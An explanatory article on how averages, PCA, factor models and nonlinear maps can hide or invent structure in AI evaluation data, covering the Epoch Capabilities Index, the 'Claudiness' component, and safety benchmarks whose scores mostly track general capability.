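# When low-dimensional summaries of AI models mislead safety conclusions

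## What low-dimensional summaries keep and what they lose

A low-dimensional summary reduces many measurements to one or a few numbers, or to a flat picture. A grade point average and a flat map of the Earth are both examples. People often consult such summaries when making decisions about AI safety. Developers rate a model's overall ability with a capability index, a single score fitted to the model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests with known answers). Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks track how far a model's internal state moves along one direction that they associate with a trait such as dishonesty, or they plot thousands of internal states as dots on a page.

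Full-dimensional evidence means the measurements before reduction: every benchmark score, the whole internal state, the behaviour itself. A summary deliberately keeps less than that. Whether it has misled anybody depends on how it was used, so for each of the nine AI cases below, we ask what people concluded, which summary they relied on, and what the full-dimensional evidence showed.

### Vectors, projections and residuals

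A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A model's scores on six tests form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with six perpendicular axes, one for each test. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), its internal state at each layer is also a vector, often thousands of numbers long, which researchers call the activation.

To project a vector is to pick a direction and record how far the vector reaches along it. For a vector h and a direction v the projection is

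p = h·v / |v|

where h·v means "multiply the matching entries and add up the results" and |v| is the length of v. Take h = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0). Then h·v is 6, |v| is 2, and p is 3. The 4 has gone. The vector (3, 4000) has exactly the same projection.

An average is also a projection, up to a fixed scale factor, onto the direction that weights every test equally. Suppose model X scores 60 on each of six tests, while model Y scores 56 on five of them and 80 on the sixth, which measures skill at cyberattacks. Both models average 60, so we can't distinguish them by their averages.

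Residuals, the differences between the actual scores and those a summary predicts, can show what an average hides. Suppose models X and Y both average 60 on six tests, and we use that average to predict every score. X's residuals are all zero, while Y's are −4 on five tests and +20 on the cyberattack test. Chance alone produces some residuals, so their size matters. With 100 independent questions per test, a score near 60 has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance could easily explain the −4s, but +20 is four standard errors, and an evaluator deciding which model needs extra safeguards would want to know about it.

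### Principal components, factor models and nonlinear maps

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds its directions from the data, whereas averaging uses a direction fixed in advance. The analyst subtracts the mean from each measurement, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Each of these directions, or components, is a weighted sum of the original measurements. The analyst keeps the first few and drops the others. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more variance or reconstructs the data with less squared error. This guarantee doesn't cover other properties of the data.

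Psychologists mostly use a different tool, the factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few unobserved quantities plus error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one test-taker's scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, or factors. The table L holds the "loadings", which set how strongly each ability affects each test, and e holds a separate error term for every test. PCA uses nearly the same equation with e set to zero. De Bodt and colleagues explain that a probabilistic version of PCA does include noise, but treats it as equally strong on every measurement. If one benchmark has an odd answer format that lowers some models' scores, a factor model can capture the effect in that benchmark's error term, whereas PCA has to include it in the components.

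Model Y's cyberattack skill would also end up in the error term. A one-factor model fitted to many ordinary AI models would give Y a general ability close to X's and record most of Y's surplus on test six as error, along with the effects of badly worded questions. No one can tell from the equation alone whether that error reflects a flaw in the test or a real and specific ability. Somebody has to check, for instance by giving Y a second cyberattack test.

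Averages, PCA and factor models are all linear, meaning they multiply and add. Nonlinear maps such as t-SNE and UMAP shift points around on a page until near neighbours in the full data are, as far as possible, near neighbours in the picture. The picture's axes have no meaning of their own. Some distortion is unavoidable. For example, three points on a sheet of paper can all be the same distance from one another, as the corners of a triangle, but a fourth point at that distance from all three would have to lie off the sheet.

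### What "variance explained" measures

Analysts usually defend a PCA summary by citing the share of variance it explains, which is the variance along the components they kept divided by the total variance. Kearns cites an analysis by Ruan and colleagues of 77 language models on seven benchmarks, in which three components explained 96.7 percent of the variance and the first alone explained about 80 percent.

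The X and Y example shows what the remainder can contain. A sample might contain 99 models that each score the same on all six tests, with scores that average 60 across models and have a standard deviation of 15. When model Y is added, the first principal component is the plain average of the six tests, and it explains 99.6 percent of the variance. Y's strength at cyberattacks lies entirely in the other 0.4 percent. Variance is a total over the whole sample, so it gives most weight to differences that are large and common, and little to a dangerous ability that only one model in a hundred has.

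*The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) works through a similar case with two measurements. Common events, which make up 99 percent of the data, spread widely from left to right and only a little up and down. Rare events form a tight cluster a short way above them. The horizontal direction holds 98.8 percent of the variance, so an analyst who keeps one component keeps that one. The rare events sit in the middle of the common ones along this direction, and even where the rare events are most concentrated, common ones outnumber them about ten to one. A simple cut-off along the discarded vertical direction catches practically every rare event and wrongly flags 0.6 percent of the common ones.

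Tembine also proves that PCA can keep more than 99.9999 percent of the variance while losing all information about the rare class. The proof assumes that the rare class depends only on the dropped directions and that these are independent of the kept ones, which Tembine describes as the worst case. In a simulation with the same assumptions, PCA kept 95.2 percent of the variance, but a classifier using the kept components ranked rare events above common ones 51 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Its overall accuracy was still 99 percent, because calling every event common is nearly always right. The assumptions guaranteed that the classifier would fail to pick out rare events, so the results on real data are more informative. On a set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, PCA kept some of the signal but not much. A classifier ranked fraudulent payments above legitimate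 ones 62 percent of the time after PCA, and 91 percent after a projection that took the cost of a missed fraud into account.

Ordinary training can also make an important signal faint. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. The easy question had a simple linear rule, and the hard one had a highly nonlinear rule. The network answered both perfectly on inputs it had not seen. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard answer for about 5 percent. A plot of the top components clearly separated the inputs by the easy answer but showed almost nothing about the hard one.

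The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the hard question first, so the order of learning was part of the cause. They found similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also showed that the imbalance affects which features a model uses in a later classification task, so variance does have some meaning. But variance is a poor guide to which computations the network performs, and a worse guide to which of them could do harm.

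### Five distortions

The network with two questions is an example of *hidden change*, where a difference that matters lies in a direction the summary drops. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brains with artificial networks, because their usual measures of similarity also favour high-variance signals. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both questions looked very similar, by such measures, to one trained on the easy question alone.

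The opposite error is *false structure*, meaning clusters, curves or trends that come from the method rather than the data. Single-cell biologists, who map thousands of cells by their gene activity, have argued about it for years. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) took a UMAP map fitted to real cells and ran evenly scattered artificial points through it. The resulting pattern resembled that of the cells. This is a null comparison, which runs the same method on random or structureless data to see what the method produces by itself. Visualization researchers have also written extensively about the problem. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on unreliable flat maps and found that the field puts more effort into inventing new mapping methods than into evaluating or interpreting them.

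A correction to a misleading plot can also mislead. A textbook PCA plot of 88 fossil teeth, each with nine measurements, keeps about 95 percent of the variance and seems to show clusters. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, argues that the teeth really form a ring with no clusters. The ring is clear only under cosine distance, which compares the directions of points from the centre and ignores how far out they lie. But when centred points lie nearly in a plane, as these do, ignoring their distances from the centre puts them close to a circle whatever shape they had before, so the ring may come from the choice of distance. Running the same analysis on a flat cloud of points with no structure would help to settle this.

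*Sample dependence* means that the axes change with the models, benchmarks or prompts that the analyst includes. The problem is well known in population genetics, where researchers use PCA to plot people by their DNA. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, derived the positions of two populations on the first component and showed that they depend on how many people the researcher samples from each. With 80 people from one population and 20 from the other, the smaller group sits four times as far from the centre as the larger. For nine populations on a square grid with equal migration between neighbours, PCA reproduced the grid when the samples were equal in size but distorted it when they were unequal. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, goes further and argues from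 twelve test cases that researchers can easily steer PCA toward a result they want. This doesn't make every published plot wrong, but readers need to know who was in the sample. The same applies to AI models. If 30 of the hundred models above were like Y, the direction that separates them from the rest would hold about 10 percent of the variance instead of 0.4 percent, and few analysts would drop it, even though Y itself would be the same.

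*Non-uniqueness* means that several axes or directions fit the data equally well, so the fit cannot show whether the name given to one of them is right. This is an old problem in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Suppose a factor model gives a student 70 for mathematics and 50 for language. An equivalent model could give the same student 60 for general ability and 10 for a tilt toward mathematics. Each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, and both predict the same test scores, so the scores cannot show which pair is the real one. Mathematically, multiplying L by any invertible matrix R and f by the inverse of R leaves the product Lf unchanged.

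Geneticists had a similar problem with European DNA. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues saw smooth gradients in the principal components across the continent and interpreted them as traces of ancient expansions. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts how Novembre and Stephens then showed that similar gradients can arise without any expansion, if people merely tend to be related to those who live nearby. François and colleagues later simulated the spread of early farmers and found that an expansion often produces a gradient perpendicular to its direction of travel, so someone who correctly inferred an expansion could still have got its direction wrong.

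Finally, a summary may suffer *failure on new cases*, meaning that it is accurate on the data used to fit it but inaccurate elsewhere. Psychometricians guard against this by checking whether a score predicts results on tests that weren't used to produce it. Kearns ran this check on 4,395 language models and 19 groups of reasoning questions. A statistical model with separate error terms predicted results on the held-out groups better than the PCA-based method did. Kearns had expected this, reasoning that PCA absorbs the quirks of whichever tests are in the sample. However, the better-performing method also accounted for each language model's size, so its advantage can't be attributed to the error terms alone.

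### Why analysts use summaries all the same

Nobody can see a pattern by looking at six thousand numbers. De Bodt and colleagues defend flat maps as a way to notice things no one thought to test for, and report that their own maps have exposed duplicate samples, wrong labels and clusters of retracted papers. But a good picture is persuasive whether or not it is accurate. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the networks' parameters and found that several methods still drew nearly the same highlights. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024), a reply to Chari and Pachter, defends cell maps as a source of hypotheses, provided researchers then check each one in the full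 data. That seems the right approach, although it depends on researchers actually doing those checks.

Averaging tests into a single score also reduces noise. If each of six tests has an independent standard error of 5 points, their average has a standard error of about 2, so the average is more reliable than any single test for judging whether a model is better overall. It doesn't help answer the question about cyberattacks, because five of the six tests are irrelevant to it.

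A score can also be estimated when some results are missing. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and few models have taken all of them. A factor model can estimate a model's ability from the tests it did take, as long as results from enough other models link those tests to the rest. The estimate assumes that the missing results would have followed the usual pattern. If model Y had skipped the cyberattack test, its five scores of 56 would have led to a prediction of about 56 on the sixth, 24 points too low.

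Benchmarks also become less useful over time. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that had evaluated 4,576 models on six benchmarks, stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its creators judged those benchmarks obsolete. As a result, few tests have been run on both 2023 and 2026 models and can still distinguish between them. Statistical methods from educational testing, chiefly item response theory, can place these models on one scale through chains of overlapping tests, and a capability index built this way can track progress over years in which no single benchmark stayed useful.

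## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the single factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, whose numbers are not directly comparable to the ECI's. By September 2026 the ECI covered 264 language models and 59 benchmarks, ranging from mathematics and programming to chess puzzles, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The ECI gives each model one number that predicts most benchmark scores quite well, though analysts disagree about why.

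### From scores to an index

Item response theory starts from the idea that a result depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

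Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The predicted score for a model with an ECI of 150 is therefore σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)), or 72 percent. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model's predicted score is 59 percent. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

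The formula can also convert a benchmark score into an estimate of capability. One extra percentage point on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.2 ECI points near the middle of the curve, but to more than 3 between 98 and 99 percent. A benchmark is therefore almost useless for ranking models if most of them get nearly perfect scores or if nearly all of them fail.

Overlapping tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an older and a newer benchmark each have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the older one and scores 50 percent, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on the older benchmark and 12 percent on the newer, which puts its capability 20 points above the first difficulty and 20 below the second. The newer benchmark is therefore 40 points more difficult. Model C takes only the newer benchmark and scores 50 percent, so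 its capability is 40 points above A's.

This comparison depends entirely on B. If the older benchmark's answers had leaked into B's training data, B's 88 percent would be too high and the estimated gap between A and C too large. Real data contain many models in B's position, and their errors partly cancel unless most newer models have seen the old answers.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They dropped any model with three scores or fewer, because such a model does little to link benchmarks together. They then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This meant estimating 253 numbers from the 1,324 scores.

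Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25 percent, so a raw score of 25 percent becomes zero. Epoch AI also lowers the maximum score to account for faulty questions. It found errors in 43 percent of the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so it treats 57 percent as a perfect score. A raw score of 40 percent then becomes 70 percent. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. The ECI therefore describes a model near its best, which is sensible for safety purposes, although users may rarely see that performance.

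The ECI scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The arbitrariness is harmless because it doesn't affect the order of the models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but an ECI of 160 has no absolute meaning. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in its *Publications*.

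### The Bayesian version

In the same month, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit, which found one best value for every quantity, with a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts from wide ranges of possible values and uses the benchmark scores to work out how plausible each combination is. It makes no assumptions about a model's release date, developer or training compute. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90 percent interval for each model. The two anchor models' index values are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

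The new version also estimates a noise level, s_b, for each benchmark. Actual scores vary around the predicted score μ with a standard deviation of 2s_b√(μ(1 − μ)). If s_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50 percent and 6 points at 90 percent.

These intervals are calculated on the assumption that the one-number formula is correct. If a model is exceptionally good at one kind of task, the fit treats much of its extra performance on those tasks as noise, just as a one-factor model did with model Y's cyberattack skill. A narrow interval means that the scores give a precise estimate of the model's position on the scale, but it is not evidence that the model is equally good at different kinds of task.

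Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, as Epoch AI does in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The index uses whole-benchmark scores instead, because most benchmarks have only a public average. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit, even though no model's answers had changed.

### How well one number does

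Ho and colleagues checked their predictions against the actual scores. On average, the index accounted for 71 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81 percent on those with more than 40. That is a good result for a single number, although the index had been fitted to those same scores.

The researchers also compared the index with a measure from outside its data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The researchers used about 60 percent of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The index explained 85 percent of the variance, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same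 test. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so anyone repeating this test on the current version would have to remove them first.

The overall trend doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated pace of progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on their original scale, with a central estimate of 0.55. They also compared benchmarks whose results developers advertise with benchmarks that developers ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

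Ho and colleagues treat capability as one quantity, though they write that this is "of course not the case." They adopted the assumption for simplicity, to find out whether the simplest version of the idea would be informative. They also name several models that the index describes badly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

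### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for patterns like this by running PCA on the data behind the index. PCA needs a complete table, and many of the benchmark scores are missing. Burnham kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, then filled each remaining gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

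The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and broadly similar in size, so it was close to a plain average of the scores. The second had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Burnham first described it as seeming to combine skill at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who saw the same list said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

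Burnham then ran PCA on random tables of the same shape for comparison. The first component of the real data was far larger than any component of the random data. The second was borderline, and the others were no larger than expected from noise.

The filled-in scores are a reason for some caution about the borderline result. Filling gaps using scores from similar models tends to strengthen patterns already in the table. If two Claude models have similar scores on the tests they share, each model's missing scores will be filled in using the other's, and the two will look more alike than their observed scores show. Random tables are a fair comparison only if they have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

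Later models provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to calculate an index for one field by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimating the model's capability from only its scores in that field. The cybersecurity version also uses benchmarks outside the general index. With this method, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models, including recent ones, scored above their general ECI in software engineering. They usually scored below it in mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI.

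So half of the pattern has held up in models built after Burnham's analysis, while the other half may be weakening. We would expect this if the second component mostly reflects one company's priorities. The component would change if Anthropic trained its models differently or if the sample contained fewer of them.

### Three explanations for one large factor

Burnham offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

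As Burnham says, benchmark scores look roughly the same whether one improvement caused another or a company paid for both. PCA and factor models use only the pattern of models' scores, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which may be somewhat stronger evidence, but they might buy such data even if training on it improved performance everywhere. Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores also track general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

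Psychologists had a similar argument a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate artificial test scores from many independent elements. Different tests shared different elements, and no element was common to all of them. The scores still had the pattern of correlations that Spearman had taken as a sign of a general factor.

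Suppose there are 100 independent abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. More generally, if one test draws on a fraction p of the abilities and another on a fraction q, the expected correlation is √(pq). A one-factor model in which the tests have loadings of √p and √q predicts the same correlation. On average, then, correlations alone can't distinguish Thomson's many abilities from Spearman's single one.

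With 30 such tests, the first principal component would explain about 52 percent of the variance, close to Burnham's result. The match proves nothing, because we can get almost any percentage by choosing how much the tests overlap. If each test drew on 77 abilities instead of 50, the first component of seven tests would explain about 80 percent, as Ruan and colleagues found.

AI benchmarks seem likely to overlap in this way. Repairing software and answering chemistry questions both require a model to follow instructions, keep track of a long text and avoid slips in arithmetic. Thomson's account also differs from Burnham's contingent world, in which developers work on everything at once, so the scores would rise together even if the tests had nothing in common.

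Benchmark scores can't show whether models have one general ability or many separate ones, but the answer matters for safety. If one ability drives everything, a rising index is a sign that dangerous skills nobody has tested may be rising too, and leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data may achieve little. If abilities are separate, a developer might hold one down while raising the rest, or raise one sharply with hardly any effect on the index. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to train models on one skill and measure the effect on the others.

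### The shared time trend

Newer models do better at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a large common factor. For example, skill at mathematics and skill at programming could be uncorrelated among models released in the same year, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both averages rise by 6 points a year, the correlation between the two skills is 0.74 across five years of models, with equal numbers from each year.

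In real data, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between fields (0.68) as within them (0.79), according to Epoch AI's summary, but its notes on method reverse the two figures. Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend heavily on the models' release dates. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

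The index and METR's time horizons both rise with release date, which may explain part of their correlation. Safety benchmarks can appear to measure the same thing as capability for the same reason. A stricter check would compare models released within a few months of one another, or subtract the trend over time first. But this leaves fewer models and smaller differences between them, so noise makes up more of the remaining variation.

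The shared rise in scores is real, and it is the right thing to measure when asking how far the best models have come since 2023. But correlations across many years make it look more certain than it is that a new model that is strong at mathematics will also be strong at biology compared with its contemporaries.

### How many factors?

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors in benchmark scores. Kearns reviews three earlier analyses, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024), and Ruan and colleagues (2024), and adds a fourth.

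| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | Factor model, factors left open | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | OpenLLM Leaderboard tasks | Factor model, factors specified in advance | One general factor and one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | PCA | Three components, the first much the largest |
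| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 groups of reasoning questions | Factor model that includes model size | No dominant factor once size is included |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues named their factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The language modelling factor depended on tasks such as completing passages of ordinary text, so an analyst who leaves those tasks out cannot find it.

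Sample size also matters. Burnell and colleagues had fewer models than tasks, and their factor model scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, which they expected with so few models. Social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a leaderboard and removed the many that were slightly altered copies of others. They first tried to sort the tasks by a theory of human abilities, with separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge and so on, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The factor model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

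Part of the dispute is over how to describe the data. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, and their comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51. Researchers can usually re-express correlated factors as a general factor plus what is left over, much as they could describe a student's marks in mathematics and language as general ability plus a tilt toward one subject. So "three factors" and "one general factor with something extra" may describe quite similar data.

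The studies disagree more substantially about model size. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Bigger models do better on most tests, and human test-takers have no equivalent of this size difference. When Kearns's factor model let size influence each ability directly, the dominant factor disappeared. Earlier results only partly support this argument. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size, so the two share about half their variance. In the larger sample of Ilić and Gignac, size explained only 25 percent of the variance in the general factor. Most of that variance must come from something else, perhaps the quantity and quality of training data. Kearns's questions also all come from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so they cover a narrower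 range than the ECI.

### Refitting the index with four axes

In September 2026, researchers refitted the index with four abilities per model instead of one so that they could include humans alongside the models. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single ranking of ability and difficulty can't produce both patterns.

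The new version gives each benchmark a difficulty and four positive loadings, which set how much each ability counts. It adds the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and converts the result into a score with an S-shaped curve. The researchers included nine levels of human test-taker alongside the models, from the average person to committees of experts.

Their table was only 6 percent full, with about six scores per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the same method on the same data produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as less-skilled people at everything, and still got two sets. All the runs produced the same axes only after the researchers added a mild expectation that each new release in a family of models improves on the last. With three axes and the same assumptions, the runs again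 produced different sets.

This non-uniqueness is more serious than the choice of zero point, because different axes can rank the models differently. The result depends partly on assumptions about human skill and AI progress. Both are reasonable, but the assumption about AI progress would be misleading for a model that got worse at something.

The researchers named the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. They based each name on the benchmarks most closely aligned with that axis, and the names can mislead. Every AI model since 2023 is above every human level on the scientific axis. That result depends on tests such as the chemistry questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, on which experts score 43 percent and the best model scores 81 percent. The researchers say the axis has more to do with breadth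 of recall than with doing science. The benchmarks that most purely define the legacy axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so that axis may partly reflect when people used certain tests.

Even the final version had two solutions. Six of its ten runs agreed on one. The other four used the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but placed the human levels and 18 older or smaller models differently. Frontier models barely moved, but how they compared with people changed. The best models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence in the majority solution, but not in the minority one. The minority solution also had AI overtaking every human level in agentic work soon, whereas the majority solution had it overtaking the highest level, a committee of experts, in mid-2027. The majority forecast alone doesn't show how much it depends on where a handful of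 human scores place people.

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-axis version, beating it by about 1,000 on the researchers' measure, with an uncertainty of 33. The added assumptions contributed only about 107 of that. The comparison covered humans as well as AI models, and included the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis was bound to get wrong. It shows convincingly that humans and AI models don't fit on one scale, but it is less clear how much four axes would help with AI models alone.

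The ECI's single axis therefore has advantages for ranking AI models. It fits well, and its result doesn't switch between different sets of axes. It is less suited to uneven models, such as model Y with its skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI while being very capable in its own field.

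## Safety benchmarks that mostly track general capability

Analysts can also use a capability score to check what other tests measure. Developers publish results on benchmarks of truthfulness, ethics or bias as evidence that a model is safe. If such a benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, its results may add little information. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on dozens of safety benchmarks and found that about half correlated strongly with general capability. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, but later researchers have run similar checks on newer ones.

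### How to calculate a capability correlation

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and general knowledge. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that none would dominate just because its scores were widely spread. Then they ran PCA and used each model's value on the first component as its capability score. These scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

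Next they took a safety benchmark, reversed its scale if necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores. This correlation depends only on how each set of scores ranks the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The first component explained 70.8 percent of the variance among the chat models and, in a separate analysis, 78.3 percent among 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. The chat figure is about what we would expect from the correlations between the benchmarks. If every pair of b benchmarks has a correlation of r, the first component explains (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. The 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, which gives 70 percent. Kearns's objection that such a component mostly reflects model size applies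 here too. Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores directly with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models, and mostly got similar results.

They used two comparisons to judge what counts as a high correlation. American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two tests meant to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 0.815. Ordinary AI benchmarks have the average of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. These are some of their results for chat models:

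| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
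| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless play in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

WMDP correlates with capability about as strongly as QuALITY does, but negatively, because more knowledge lowers a model's safety score. Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to misuse, since a developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable.

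### The mistaken conclusion

Suppose a developer trains a larger model, sees its TruthfulQA score rise from 50 to 60, and announces progress on safety. If other models of the same capability already score about 59, capability alone predicts about nine of the ten points. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They compare it to the jangle fallacy from psychology, the belief that two things must differ because they have different names.

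Some questions in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, are ambiguous. They leave out the information needed to answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Other questions supply the information and serve as a control. Scores on the control questions correlated with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the control questions as a safety result.

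The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's confidence is justified, depends partly on accuracy. It is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so lower scores are better. A model that is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 95 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time is overconfident but scores better, at 0.09. Across chat models, better Brier scores correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, while lower calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

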